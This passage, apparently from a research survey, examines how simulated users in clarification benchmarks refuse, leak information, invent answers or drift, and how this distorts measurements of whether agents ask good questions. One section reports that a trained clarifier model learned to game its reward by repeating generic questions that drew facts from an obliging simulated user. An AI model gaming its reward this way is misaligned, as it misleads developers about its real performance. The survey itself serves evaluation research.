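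In their test on 250 of these reports, the full report could answer only about 37% of GPT-5's questions and 34% of GPT-5 nano's. Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could see or copy, such as an error trace or the Python version. Unanswerable ones were more likely to be about the software's inner workings, such as "What is the middleware execution order?", which is about how the parts of a program call each other. The differences between the two groups were modest, so no single phrasing guarantees an answer.

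The missing 63% overstates what real users don't know. Someone who reported a bug still has the computer on which it happened, and could run a command or check a setting that the report never mentioned. Vijayvargiya and colleagues list "Run pytest -v and share output" as a good question because it asks for something a user can do. Their simulated user can't run the command, so it can share the output only if somebody had already pasted it into the report. Real users may also know less than the full report contains, for instance if other people helped write it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that the error could go either way.

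This limits what a low precision score can show. If an agent asks for a detail that a real user could look up in a minute, a simulated user with only the written task will refuse, and the question will count as wasted under a strict score. HiL-Bench reduces the problem by requiring that the stored blockers be the main obstacle to success, so the agent shouldn't need other facts. But the agent can't know that when it asks, and a careful engineer might have asked some of the questions that HiL-Bench counts as irrelevant.

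Vijayvargiya and colleagues also tested whether answerable questions help an agent finish its work. They trained a small model, CLARITI, to write questions before a separate coding agent began the repair. Its training rewarded four qualities: the questions had to ask for something not already in the shortened report, differ from one another, have answers in the full report, and concern information that earlier tests had linked to success. The outcome here is the share of bugs that the coding agent fixed:

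| Source of the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report | Share the full report could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| CLARITI, trained without the reward for answerable questions | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| CLARITI, trained without the reward for useful information | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
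| Full report, no questions needed | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. When trained without the reward for answerable questions, it fixed barely more bugs than the agent that asked nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions are harmful because they fill the agent's instructions with useless text.

The figures only partly support that conclusion. The two versions of CLARITI that each had one reward removed asked about 0.85 answerable questions per report (2.5 × 34% and 2.2 × 39%) and similar numbers of unanswerable ones (about 1.6 and 1.3), yet the first fixed 24.4% of the bugs and the second 32.0%. GPT-5 nano asked about 3.4 unanswerable questions per report and still fixed 29.6%. Something besides the number of unanswerable questions must therefore have affected success, such as which facts the answerable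 questions uncovered. With only 250 reports, chance could also account for a good part of the 7.6-point gap between the two versions.

### Users who could answer but do not

Reluctance is a separate design choice, because a simulated user can know the answer, understand the question and still not give a useful reply. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains dialogues with six kinds of user. A precise user supplies the missing detail. A vague one gives part of it or sounds undecided, and an off-topic one talks about something else. A contradictory user gives inconsistent replies, a mistaken one states something false, and a refusing one declines to clarify or urges the assistant to proceed.

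The dataset starts from 1,020 ambiguous requests, each paired with a clarifying question, and includes one dialogue per request for each of the six simulated users, 6,120 in total. The model under test reads a conversation up to a certain point and must either ask again or answer. Because the conversations are fixed in advance, every model reacts to the same replies, so the test isolates how a reply affects the decision to ask. It does not measure how well the model finishes the task.

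Luo and colleagues count an answer as the correct move after a precise reply or a refusal, and another question as correct after the other four. Their accuracy figures can therefore be converted into the share of dialogues in which a model asks again:

| The user's reply | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen-2.5-7B | Average of ten models | Correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
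| Precise | 31% | 63% | 51% | 3% | 34% | Answer |
| Vague or partial | 82% | 95% | 96% | 37% | 77% | Ask |
| Off-topic | 89% | 96% | 95% | 60% | 84% | Ask |
| Contradictory | 82% | 92% | 97% | 42% | 79% | Ask |
| Factually wrong | 70% | 94% | 84% | 39% | 73% | Ask |
| Refusal | 59% | 64% | 86% | 27% | 56% | Answer |

Models ask more follow-up questions when the simulated user's replies are vague. Averaged over the ten models, the rate of asking again is 34% after a precise reply and 77% after a vague one. The difference is 51 percentage points for GPT-4.1 but 32 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often asked another question even after a precise reply.

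Models also differed widely in how often they asked again after a refusal. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 86% of cases and the small model Qwen-2.5-7B in 27%. Qwen also tended to stop asking after replies that left the request unclear, so its low rate doesn't show that it understood the refusal. Claude asked again at nearly the same rate after a refusal as after a precise reply, which suggests that the user's wish to move on had little effect on whether it asked.

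Luo and colleagues also report that models become less accurate as a dialogue continues. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, falls from 87.4% at the first turn to 50.6% at the second. Much of this fall seems to come from the scoring method. A dialogue appears to count as correct at the second turn only if the model also made the right choice at the first, so accuracy would fall even if models handled each turn equally well. Qwen's average accuracy across the six kinds of reply is 57.9%, and multiplying this by its first-turn accuracy gives 50.6%, the reported second-turn figure. The same calculation comes within one point of the reported figure for all ten models.

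Whether an agent should ask again after a refusal depends on why the simulated user refused. In ClarifyMT-Bench, asking again is a mistake because the user has chosen not to answer. In HiL-Bench, an agent that receives "irrelevant question" after a broad question about a real blocker has to ask again because it can't finish without the answer. An agent trained to respect refusals could therefore do worse in HiL-Bench, while one trained to rephrase until it gets a result could irritate the kind of user ClarifyMT-Bench simulates. A designer can avoid this conflict by having the simulated user give a reason, such as "I don't understand what you're asking" or "I don't want to decide that now".

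Luo and colleagues found that models respond better when they first try to identify the type of user. Their method, ClarifyAgent, has a model label the user as one of the six types, track which details are still missing, and then decide whether to ask. With Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the share of refusals that the model followed with another question from 56% to 18%. However, the same six types were used to produce the test dialogues, which gave the method an advantage it would not have with people who fit none of them.

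### Putting a number on patience

Written personas leave the language model to decide how reluctant to be. A state machine, like the one in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, lets the designer set this with numbers. One number can limit how many facts the user gives in an answer, and another can be the probability of refusing a valid question. The program can also give the user a patience budget, which the agent uses up as it talks:

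b(t+1) = b(t) − c(a)

Here b(t) is the patience left at turn t, a is the agent's action, and c(a) is how much patience that action uses. Suppose the user in the archive task starts with 5 units and stops replying when none are left. A question about a hidden fact uses 1 unit, and any other question uses 2. An agent that asks only about the four hidden facts learns them all and has 1 unit left. An agent that starts with two questions about file formats has 1 unit left, so it can learn only one fact. Its recall is 25%, though it might have reached 100% if the user's patience were unlimited.

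Random refusals lengthen the conversation even for an agent that asks only good questions. If the user refuses with probability r each time and the agent keeps asking, the agent needs 1 ÷ (1 − r) attempts per fact on average. When r is one half, that is two attempts per fact, or eight for the four facts in the archive task. Designers who don't want bad luck to block an agent forever can make the user disclose a fact the third time the agent asks for it. The average is then 1 + r + r², because the agent needs a second attempt with probability r and a third with probability r². With r still at one half, that is 1.75 attempts per fact, or seven for all four.

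Such a user would make a persistent agent ask 75% more questions on average without changing its ask rate in a task-first test. Question precision would stay at 100% if a refused question still counts as hitting its blocker, but would fall to about 57% (4 ÷ 7) if only answered questions count. Forced disclosure also rewards agents for repeating a refused question, which ClarifyMT-Bench marks as wrong.

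Most of the tests described here have no such budget. VagueBench ends a conversation after ten turns, but its vaguest requests leave out only about five details on average, so an assistant can waste half its turns and still recover every detail.

An agent can also learn about the user's patience before it asks anything. In the experiment by Pu and colleagues, describing the user as a busy executive instead of a waiting supervisor cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's questions from 266 to 124. Without a user, the agent completed 39.3% of the steps that the test checks. Access to the supervisor raised this by 25.6 points, and access to the executive raised it by 16.7.

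The questions the agent dropped were less valuable than the ones it kept. With the executive, each question added 0.13 points on average (16.7 ÷ 124). With the supervisor, the agent asked 142 more questions, which added 8.9 points, or 0.06 each. The number of questions also varied with the task, from 0.99 per run when a missing fact was critical and the supervisor was available to 0.22 when the agent could infer the fact and the user was the executive. The description alone therefore made the agent more selective, but it also left unfinished some tasks that another question might have saved.

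## Information the simulated user gives without being asked

If a simulated user gives a hidden fact before the agent asks for it, the agent has one fewer question to ask, and the test measures less clarification even though the agent hasn't changed. This is harder to notice than a simulated user refusing too much, which can leave the agent without facts it asked for.

### Three forms of leakage

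A simulated user can leak hidden facts in three ways. It can include them in its opening message, add them to an answer about something else, or reveal all of them in response to a generic question such as "Is there anything else I should know?"

Suppose an agent receives the archive task, works out which facts it lacks, and asks one precise question about each. If the simulated user volunteers nothing, the agent asks four questions. If the user opens with "move the third-quarter reports to the finance archive and delete the old copies", the agent asks two. If the opening request is vague but the user answers the first question with "The third quarter, and don't delete the signed copies", the agent asks three.

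| What the simulated user gives away | The careful agent's questions | Blocker recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| The rule about signed copies, in its answer about the quarter | 3 | 75% | 86% |
| The quarter and the archive, in its opening message | 2 | 50% | 67% |
| The quarter and the archive in its opening message, and the auditor in its answer about signed copies | 1 | 25% | 40% |
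| All four facts, in its opening message | 0 | 0% | Undefined |

The recall figures assume that a blocker counts as resolved only if the agent asked about it. The agent behaves equally well in every row, but its Ask-F1 falls from 100% to 40% and then becomes undefined, because question precision can't be calculated when the agent asks no questions.

If the simulated user leaks facts only in response to generic questions, the careful agent still needs four questions because it never asks a generic one. A lazy agent that always asks "Is there anything else I should know?" gets all four facts with one question and looks four times as efficient.

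In a task-first test, answers that give more information than the agent asked for can change the number of questions it asks but not the ask rate. In tau-bench, where the simulated customer speaks first, all three forms of unrequested information are possible, and the ask rate can change too.

A fuller opening message may also make an agent less likely to ask about what is still missing. VagueBench has two shortened versions of each request. One blurs the user's goal but keeps 77% of the information on average, and the other keeps only 19%. Zhang and colleagues showed two people samples of both alongside the complete requests, and these reviewers judged that at least 96% of each kind called for a question. GPT-5.4 asked about 10.8% of the sparse requests but only 1.6% of the fuller ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked about 8% to 9% of both, so the effect may vary by model. The two versions also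 lack different kinds of information, which could explain part of GPT-5.4's drop.

Many designers forbid the simulated user from volunteering any information. VagueBench's simulated user must withhold even facts closely related to the question, so an agent that asks "any requirements for your meal?" learns the occasion but not the budget. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a phone, Claude Sonnet 5 plays the phone's owner under a similar rule. In one task, a friend has paid for two show tickets and the owner wants to pay back one share. The agent asks which friend and hears "Theo Nguyen", then asks how much and hears "$85", whereas a real person might have given both facts at once.

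Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, use the same rule in AskBench, which turns ordinary exam questions into conversations by removing facts needed for the answer. They report coverage, which is the share of answered tasks in which the model had every missing fact before it answered. They also report the share of tasks in which the model asked a needless question after it had all the missing facts. Leakage could raise both measures. If an agent always asks three questions and the user volunteers two of four missing facts, the agent reaches full coverage after its second question, and its third counts as needless.

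### Seven simulated customers, one agent

A rule against volunteering information helps only if the simulated user follows it. In an audit in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), the simulated user volunteered only 1% to 3% of the details it stated. Jain and Sandhu found much lower compliance in UserProxyBench, where they kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer.

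The study used 375 tasks from the tau-bench family: 114 in telecom, 114 in retail, 97 in banking and 50 in airline service. Seven models each played the customer once per task, for a total of 2,625 conversations. Every customer had a private description of its goal and of what it did and didn't know, and was instructed to give specific information only when the agent asked for it.

Claude Opus 4.8 turned these instructions into an average of 5.7 pass-or-fail criteria per task, and GPT-5.6-Sol checked them. Claude then graded each conversation without knowing which model had played the customer. The criteria concern only the customer's behaviour, so an agent can fail its task while the customer gets full marks, and vice versa. The faults they cover are disclosing information too early, making things up, straying from the goal, and leaving out something the agent requested.

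The User Fidelity Score is the share of conversations in which the customer passes every criterion:

fᵢ = 1 if the customer passes all the criteria in conversation i, and 0 otherwise

User Fidelity Score = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) ÷ N

The score is strict because a single fault makes the simulated customer fail the whole conversation. If it passes each of six criteria 95% of the time, independently, it scores 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

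| Model playing the customer | Tasks the agent solved | User Fidelity Score | Telecom tasks solved | Telecom fidelity | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% | 96.5% | 71.1% | $0.056 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% | 94.7% | 47.4% | $0.184 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9% | 61.2% | 89.5% | 25.4% | $0.025 |
| Gemma-31B | 73.7% | 84.5% | 91.2% | 78.1% | $0.018 |
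| Gemma-26B | 72.0% | 75.9% | 83.3% | 58.8% | $0.015 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.0% | 75.2% | 94.7% | 73.7% | $0.006 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.4% | 59.9% | 89.5% | 32.5% | $0.014 |

Mean task reward, the share of tasks solved averaged over the four domains, ranged from .644 to .796 for the same agent, depending on which model simulated the customer. Each mean has a standard error of about .02, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though it could easily explain the order of the top three. As the simulated customer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about ten times as much as Gemma-31B and broke its instructions more often.

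Premature disclosure was the most common fault, with 480 cases, compared with 134 in which the customer strayed from its goal. Jain and Sandhu scored the customers separately on disclosure and on everything else, and found almost no correlation between the two scores (.071). Without the disclosure criteria, Qwen3.6-35B would have risen from sixth place to third. A designer who wants to count an agent's questions therefore needs to check the disclosure score separately.

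### Why the success score hardly moves

Jain and Sandhu compared the agent's success in conversations with and without each fault, separately for each pairing of customer and domain. On average, success was 51.5 percentage points lower when the customer strayed from its goal, but only 4.3 points lower when it disclosed too much. The median difference for disclosure was in the other direction, with success 3.3 points higher.

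Tau-bench mainly scores the final database, which is the same whether the agent asked for an order number or the simulated customer volunteered it. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the customer broke at least one of its instructions.

In successful conversations where the customer disclosed too much, the agent asked 0.26 fewer questions and made 1.06 fewer tool calls on average, and the pattern held for all seven customers. The drop in questions is large enough to matter when comparing agents. On HiL-Bench's database tasks, for example, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex are only 0.7 questions apart.

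Changing the customer altered GPT-5.5's average number of questions by 25%. The agent's average number of turns correlated strongly with the customer's fidelity (.955 across the seven customers) and less strongly with task success (.594). More obedient customers seem to have given the agent more work.

The 25% comes from an experiment in which only the customer changed, but it includes the effects of every difference between the customers, such as whether they end a conversation early. The 0.26 concerns leakage specifically, but it is observational, because nobody assigned the leaks at random. Customers may leak more on certain tasks, and those tasks may need more or fewer questions anyway. A cleaner test would run each task twice with the same customer, once with a planted leak and once without.

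Jain and Sandhu ran each task only once per customer, so they can't tell whether a customer typically behaves a certain way on a task or did so by chance in one conversation. They also tested only one agent, GPT-5.5. With an agent that asks more questions, the customer might volunteer more of the answers before the agent can ask.

The grading is another weakness, since Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote the criteria and applied them. In telecom, the customer sometimes has to do something on its own phone, and a program can check whether it did. In 54 of 658 conversations the customer did not take a required action, but the grader still passed it on every criterion in 23 of those. This check does not measure how often the grader misses a leak. One author reviewed ten full tasks and 50 further criteria and judgments by hand, too few for a reliable error rate.

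Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested leakage more directly in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*. They ran Qwen3-8B as the agent on tau-bench, with simulated customers who either revealed information gradually or were instructed to put everything in their first message. Full disclosure removed almost every reason to ask for a missing fact, but it raised the agent's average success rate only from 15.4% to 18.0%. Qwen3-8B is weak on these tasks, so most of its failures probably had other causes, and a stronger agent might have gained more.

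### When an agent learns to exploit an obliging user

Leakage can do more harm in training, because a model can learn to bring it about. Deng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to act as a "clarifier" for a separate agent. After each of the agent's tool calls, the clarifier decides whether to put a question to the customer. Its reward measures how much the exchange helps a language model predict the customer's true goal:

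reward = average log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − average log P(goal | conversation)

The log-probability is averaged over the pieces of text in the goal, so a longer goal doesn't automatically produce a larger reward. In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers and pay with a gift card. Before any question, the average log-probability of her goal is −3.26. If the clarifier asks whether she still wants the exchange, she repeats what she has already said, the average falls to −3.32, and the reward is −0.05. If it asks how she wants to pay, she gives her gift card number, the average rises to −2.62, and the reward is 0.65.

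The clarifier's reward depends on what the answer contains, even if the question did little to elicit it. The standard simulated customer was cooperative and was instructed to reveal information gradually. In early training runs, it responded to questions like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" by revealing the next part of its goal. The clarifier soon learned to repeat such questions, which earned high rewards but didn't help on tasks that needed precise questions.

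Deng and colleagues then wrote a stricter training prompt, in which the customer answers vague questions with "No, that's all" or asks the clarifier to be more specific. After training with this prompt, the clarifier asked 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2, and the agent's success rate rose from 14.9% to 17.8%. Across five different agents, the average success rate was 27.3% with the trained clarifier and 23.6% without a clarifier.

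These figures don't measure how much the stricter prompt helped. The vague-question failure appeared in preliminary experiments, and the study reports no success rate for a clarifier trained with the obliging customer. The final tests also used the standard customer, so they don't show how well the clarifier would do with someone who ignores vague questions.

Under the stricter prompt, the reply "No, that's all" is false if the customer still has a hidden fact. Like "use your best judgement", it can lead an agent to go ahead when it shouldn't. If the simulated user asks for a more specific question instead, it discourages vague questions without that risk.

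Changing the reward can also discourage vague questions. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards each turn according to how much the user's reply changes the agent's next action. It also rewards finishing the task, and gives the information reward less weight when some attempts at a task succeed and others fail. Of the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, 58.8% were targeted questions and 12.4% were generic ones. Without the changing weight, generic questions became much more frequent and conversations grew longer. A reward for the final result may therefore limit how much agents exploit vague questions, even when the simulated user is not especially strict.

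In AskBench, Zhao and colleagues reward the agent for what its question asks, not for what the simulated user replies. During training, a language model checks which missing facts the latest question explicitly asks about. The question earns −0.8 if it targets none of them, 0.8 if it targets some, and 1.0 if it targets all. "Anything else?" should therefore earn a penalty however much the simulated user says in response. The agent can still benefit indirectly when the simulated user volunteers extra facts, because they make a correct final answer more likely, and a correct answer earns another 1.0.

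### Facts that arrive on a schedule

Some simulated users reveal hidden facts whether or not the assistant asks. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into small pieces called shards. One instruction is to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. The simulated user first asks only how long he needs. It then reveals at most one more shard per turn until the assistant answers correctly or no shards remain.

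The 15 models in the study scored 39% lower on average when they received the instruction piece by piece than when they received it all at once. They kept 95% of their original score when all the pieces arrived together as a list, so cutting up the instruction was not the main cause of the drop. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, scores fell even when the instruction came in only two parts, and splitting it further made little difference.

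Such a test is weak evidence of whether a model would ask for what it needs, because a model that never asks a question still receives every fact if it keeps the conversation going. A good question can affect which fact comes next, since the simulated user chooses the one that best fits the conversation. An assistant that gives a wrong answer will normally get a new fact, but one that asks for a hint may get only "I don't know", because the simulated user has instructions not to reward generic questions.

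The tests do show that answering early is associated with lower scores. On the programming and mathematics tasks, the average score was 30.9 when a model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Laban and colleagues suggest that early answers contain wrong assumptions that the model later fails to drop.

The stopping rule may exaggerate this difference. A conversation ends as soon as the model answers correctly, so a correct first attempt always falls in the final turn. If the fifths refer to the turns that actually took place, these successes all count as late answers. A model can also delay its answer by discussing the problem in general terms, so a late answer does not necessarily mean that it asked for clarification.

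Scheduled tests also show that an agent can have all the facts and still do poorly. When the simulated user repeated everything in one last message, GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it achieved with the full instruction. Facts also arrive in pieces in an ordinary clarification test, as answers to separate questions, so an agent could ask every necessary question and still fail because it handles scattered information badly.

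A designer could separate these two problems by running each task in three ways. Suppose an agent solves 90% of tasks when it has all the facts at the start, 70% when they arrive on a schedule, and 40% when it has to ask for them. The first drop, of 20 points, reflects trouble with scattered information, and the second, of 30 points, mainly reflects facts the agent didn't obtain by asking. For tasks like the archive one, the schedule would have to deliver each fact before the agent could do irreversible damage. An agent can revise a text answer when a new fact arrives, but learning the rule about signed copies doesn't help if the copies are already gone.

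### Real people volunteer information too

One objection to banning leakage is that real people often say more than an agent asks for. Laban and colleagues cite a study by Chang and colleagues in which people who had to convey complete written instructions through a chat window gave the entire instruction 34% of the time. Researchers who compare simulated users with people treat early disclosure as ordinary behaviour to reproduce. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) measures the share of essential identifiers, such as order numbers, that a user gives in the first message. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* measures the share of a user's words that appear in the first two messages.

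The objection is right about predictions. If each of n hidden facts has an independent probability p of appearing in the opening message, the careful agent's results are:

average number of questions = n × (1 − p)

ask rate = 1 − pⁿ

An agent that asks one question for each missing fact asks four questions when there are four facts and the user volunteers none of them, and its ask rate is 100%. If users give all four facts in 34% of openings, and each fact is given independently with probability p, then p is about 0.76. The same agent then asks 0.95 questions on average and has an ask rate of 66%. These figures are only illustrative. Chang and colleagues' participants had the full text in front of them, so people with tasks of their own may leave out more, and whether they leave out one fact may depend on whether they leave out another.

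However, accidental leakage doesn't make a test realistic. In UserProxyBench's telecom tasks, simulated customers with the same instructions had fidelity scores from 25% to 78%, largely because some leaked far more than others. With that much variation, they can't all match real customers. Simulated users may also leak the wrong things. Their instructions usually list the facts that matter for the task, so whatever they volunteer is likely to be useful. Real people don't know which facts the agent lacks, and may explain at length why they want a refund but forget to give the order number.

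How much a simulated user should volunteer depends on what the evaluation is for. If it is meant to compare how well agents find gaps in a request, the simulated user should not volunteer the missing information, so that every agent has the same gaps to find. If it is meant to predict how often an agent will question real people, the simulated user should volunteer as much as real people do, and the same kinds of facts. If there is no good data on what real people volunteer, the designer can test several levels of disclosure and report the results for each.

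In both cases, the test should record which facts the simulated user volunteered and score the agent only on those that remained hidden. If the opening message of the archive task reveals the quarter and the archive, an agent that asks about the signed copies and the auditor has found both remaining gaps, so its recall is 100% instead of 50%. The ask rate can likewise exclude runs in which nothing was missing. In the example with 34% full disclosure, the careful agent's ask rate would then be 100%, because it asked in every run where it still needed information.

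## Consistency of answers within and between conversations

A simulated user that answers the right questions and volunteers nothing can still spoil a test if its answers are unreliable. It can contradict something it said earlier, invent an answer the task doesn't contain, drift from its original goal, or answer the same question differently in another run or for another agent.

In the archive task, the correct answers are to use the third quarter and the finance archive, keep the signed copies, and notify the auditor. Suppose the other archive on the disk belongs to the legal department.

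| Failure | Example | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The user says "the third quarter", and later "the second-quarter reports, as I said" | More questions if the agent checks, lower success if it follows the later answer |
| Invention | The agent asks which archive to use, and the user names the legal one | Lower success for agents that ask, so asking looks harmful |
| Goal drift | The user ends the conversation before the agent can ask whom to notify | Lower blocker recall and lower success |
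| Unequal answers | One agent hears "the third quarter", another "the recent one" | An unfair advantage for the first agent, or extra noise if the answers vary at random between runs |

The invented archive is especially misleading. An agent that guesses between the two archives is right half the time, while one that asks and follows the answer is always wrong, so asking a good question would appear to cut the chance of success from 50% to zero. Blocker recall might not reveal the problem, because a test that counts any answer about the archive as resolving the blocker would still give the agent full credit.

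Some of the simulated user's errors help the agent, so *SEATauBench* (2026) labels serious errors by whether they made the task too easy or hindered the agent.

Serious errors are more common in some tests than in others. In *τ²-bench*, the 2025 successor to tau-bench, reviewers found errors that prevented success in 12% of retail, 13% of airline and 6% of telecom conversations. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a later test in the same family, reports only 4 such errors in 194 conversations, or 2%.

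### Consistent with what?

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, measure contradictions and departures from the instructions separately. A language model judges whether two statements agree, which gives two scores:

line-to-line consistency = lines that agree with every earlier line ÷ all lines after the first

prompt-to-line consistency = lines that agree with the instructions ÷ all lines

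Suppose the user in the archive task says "the third quarter", then "the finance archive", then "I meant the second quarter". The last line contradicts the first, so line-to-line consistency is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%, and prompt-to-line consistency is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. If the user had said "the second quarter" both times, line-to-line consistency would be 100%, although two of the three lines would be wrong. Checking only for contradictions would therefore miss a user that repeats the same wrong answer.

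Abdulhai and colleagues also use a third score, based on questions about the simulated person's beliefs. These questions might reveal that a simulated patient with social anxiety has started to sound enthusiastic about large parties, even if the patient hasn't contradicted any single earlier sentence. Training on such scores reduced inconsistency by more than 55% in simulated patients, students and chat partners.

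### Invented answers and the value of asking

In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents that operate a web browser. They took 74 tasks from existing tests and had GPT-5.6-terra play 44 people, such as a retiree on a small income or a manager with a deadline. The simulated user receives a description of its person and the original instruction, rewrites the instruction in that person's words, and answers up to five questions from the agent. The agents' average score was 0.689 with the original instructions and 0.441 with the rewritten ones.

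The agents asked 609 questions across all runs. The simulated user added details absent from the task in 78% of its answers, and gave details that conflicted with the task in 9%. Runs with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, against 0.29 for the others. The 0.29 presumably covers only runs in which the agent asked a question, since the average for all rewritten requests was much higher.

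The 78% is not an error rate, because the simulated user is instructed to answer anything the task leaves open the way its person plausibly would. It is following that instruction when it makes up a budget or a favourite cuisine. A made-up detail does harm only if it conflicts with what the scoring program expects. In one task, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated people answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. With the original instruction, the agent asked nothing and passed.

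The gap between 0.14 and 0.29 may overstate the harm from conflicting answers. Agents asked more often on tasks that they also failed with the original instruction, and conflicts may also be more common on those tasks. Wrong information from the simulated user appeared in about 27 of the 1,230 runs that scored lower than with the original instruction, so it explains little of the overall drop. It may still matter a great deal in the runs where an agent asks.

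Lapses in character mattered even less. In 11.1% of runs, the simulated user contradicted its description, often because an expert described as wanting every detail asked for a short answer. Excluding those runs changed the average drop only from 0.248 to 0.249.

Li, Cao and colleagues then tested directly whether asking helps. They reran one agent, GPT-6 Astra, and required it to ask at least one question before it acted:

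| Task and request | Runs | Usual score | Score when forced to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information, original instruction | 38 | 0.762 | 0.776 |
| Finding information, rewritten request | 152 | 0.582 | 0.549 |
| Taking an action, original instruction | 36 | 0.583 | 0.472 |
| Taking an action, rewritten request | 144 | 0.278 | 0.285 |

Across all rewritten requests, the score fell from 0.434 to 0.421, a change small enough to be chance. The largest drop was on action tasks with the original instruction, where five runs went from pass to fail and one from fail to pass. In all five failures, the simulated user had answered with a constraint that wasn't in the instruction, such as a different year or a demand to confirm by message before hiring someone. The agent obeyed and never completed the task. If forced questions made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to one would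 occur 22% of the time. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, although the cause of these five failures is clear.

The original instructions in this experiment were already complete, so the agent had little to gain from a question and could be misled by the answer. The result therefore doesn't show that asking is useless. The rewritten requests often left something out, but only 15% of GPT-6 Astra's questions in the main experiment were about a missing requirement. Even questions about a missing requirement had limited benefits. Across all nine agents, those that asked about one went on to meet it in 14 of 20 cases on action tasks, but only 10 of 33 on information tasks.

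The result therefore applies when the agent must ask questions and the simulated user makes up preferences. A fairer test of asking would repeat the experiment with a simulated user that says "I don't mind" whenever the instruction doesn't specify a preference. If the five failed tasks then passed, this would suggest that the invented answers caused the failures, rather than the questions.

### Learning from wrong answers

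Wrong answers can do more lasting damage when developers use them to train an agent. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to ask about ambiguous questions on financial tables. One such question is about an operating loss and could refer to either 2018 or 2019. The reward for a clarifying question is similar to Deng and colleagues', but it measures how much the user's reply helps a separate, unchanging model predict the correct answer rather than the user's goal.

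If the simulated user replies with the wrong year, the correct answer may become less likely, and the agent then receives a penalty for asking a good question. The agent also receives a fixed bonus for asking when the original question is ambiguous and a penalty for asking when it is clear.

GPT-4o played the user in the main experiment. Li, Wu and Meng then replaced it with two smaller models and kept everything else the same. They also checked the smaller models' answers by hand on eight ambiguous cases. In the table, clarification recall is the share of ambiguous questions on which the trained agent asked for clarification.

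| Simulated user | Answers consistent with the intended meaning | Clarification recall | Ask rate on clear questions | Answer score after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Not audited | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.768 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 of 8 | 85.6% | 22.0% | 0.752 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1 of 8 | 46.2% | 13.0% | 0.536 |

The 7B model worked almost as well as GPT-4o, but with the 3B model the agent asked about barely half as many ambiguous questions. In one case the intended period was the first to the second quarter, but when the agent asked which period, the 3B model answered "Fiscal Year 2019". That phrase appears in the simulated user's instructions as an example of a good reply, so the model may have copied it.

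Eight cases are few, but a gap of eight to one is unlikely to be chance. The evidence on training is weaker, because Li, Wu and Meng trained only one agent with each simulated user. Still, the results suggest that the simulated user in training can affect the ask rate, although the one in a task-first test can't. An agent that learned from mostly wrong answers may be right to ask less, but a test with a reliable user would record this as poor judgement.

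### The agent's wording changes the user

Simulated users that drift from their goals often lose track of details. In *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), which tests agents on hospital databases, the simulated user's most common errors that forced a rerun were leaving out a condition (42%) and ending the conversation too soon (20%). A simulated user can drift more often with some agents than with others.

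*Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (Teja, Talur and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated user on 500 travel plans. Each plan lists options to try in order, such as five models of taxi, and says what to do if they all fail. The researchers changed only how the assistant worded its replies. The user followed its plan correctly in 62.8% of cases when the assistant named only the task that had succeeded or failed, and in 92.8% when the assistant also repeated the details of its latest attempt. In one example, the user gave up on taxis after three models when the assistant named only the task, but went on to the fourth, which was available, when the assistant repeated the details.

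The repeated details served as the user's memory. In the archive task, an agent that writes "Third quarter, finance archive. Whom should I notify?" might therefore get more reliable answers than one that writes "Thanks. Whom should I notify?" Anyone reading only the final score would attribute the difference to the agent's skill. Teja and colleagues had set the models' randomness to zero, so removing randomness from a simulated user doesn't make it behave the same way with every agent.

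Their remedy is to have the simulated user write down after each turn what it has tried, what happened, and what to do next. Across five styles of reply, this cut the standard deviation of its success rate from 12.4 points to 2.0. When the record left out whether the last attempt had worked, the user kept asking for more taxis after booking one, and its success rate fell to 35.0%. The full record made a smaller, 32-billion-parameter model perform worse. These plans take 11 to 38 steps, so drift is probably less common when a user only has to answer a few questions. A state machine avoids much of the problem because an ordinary program keeps the record.

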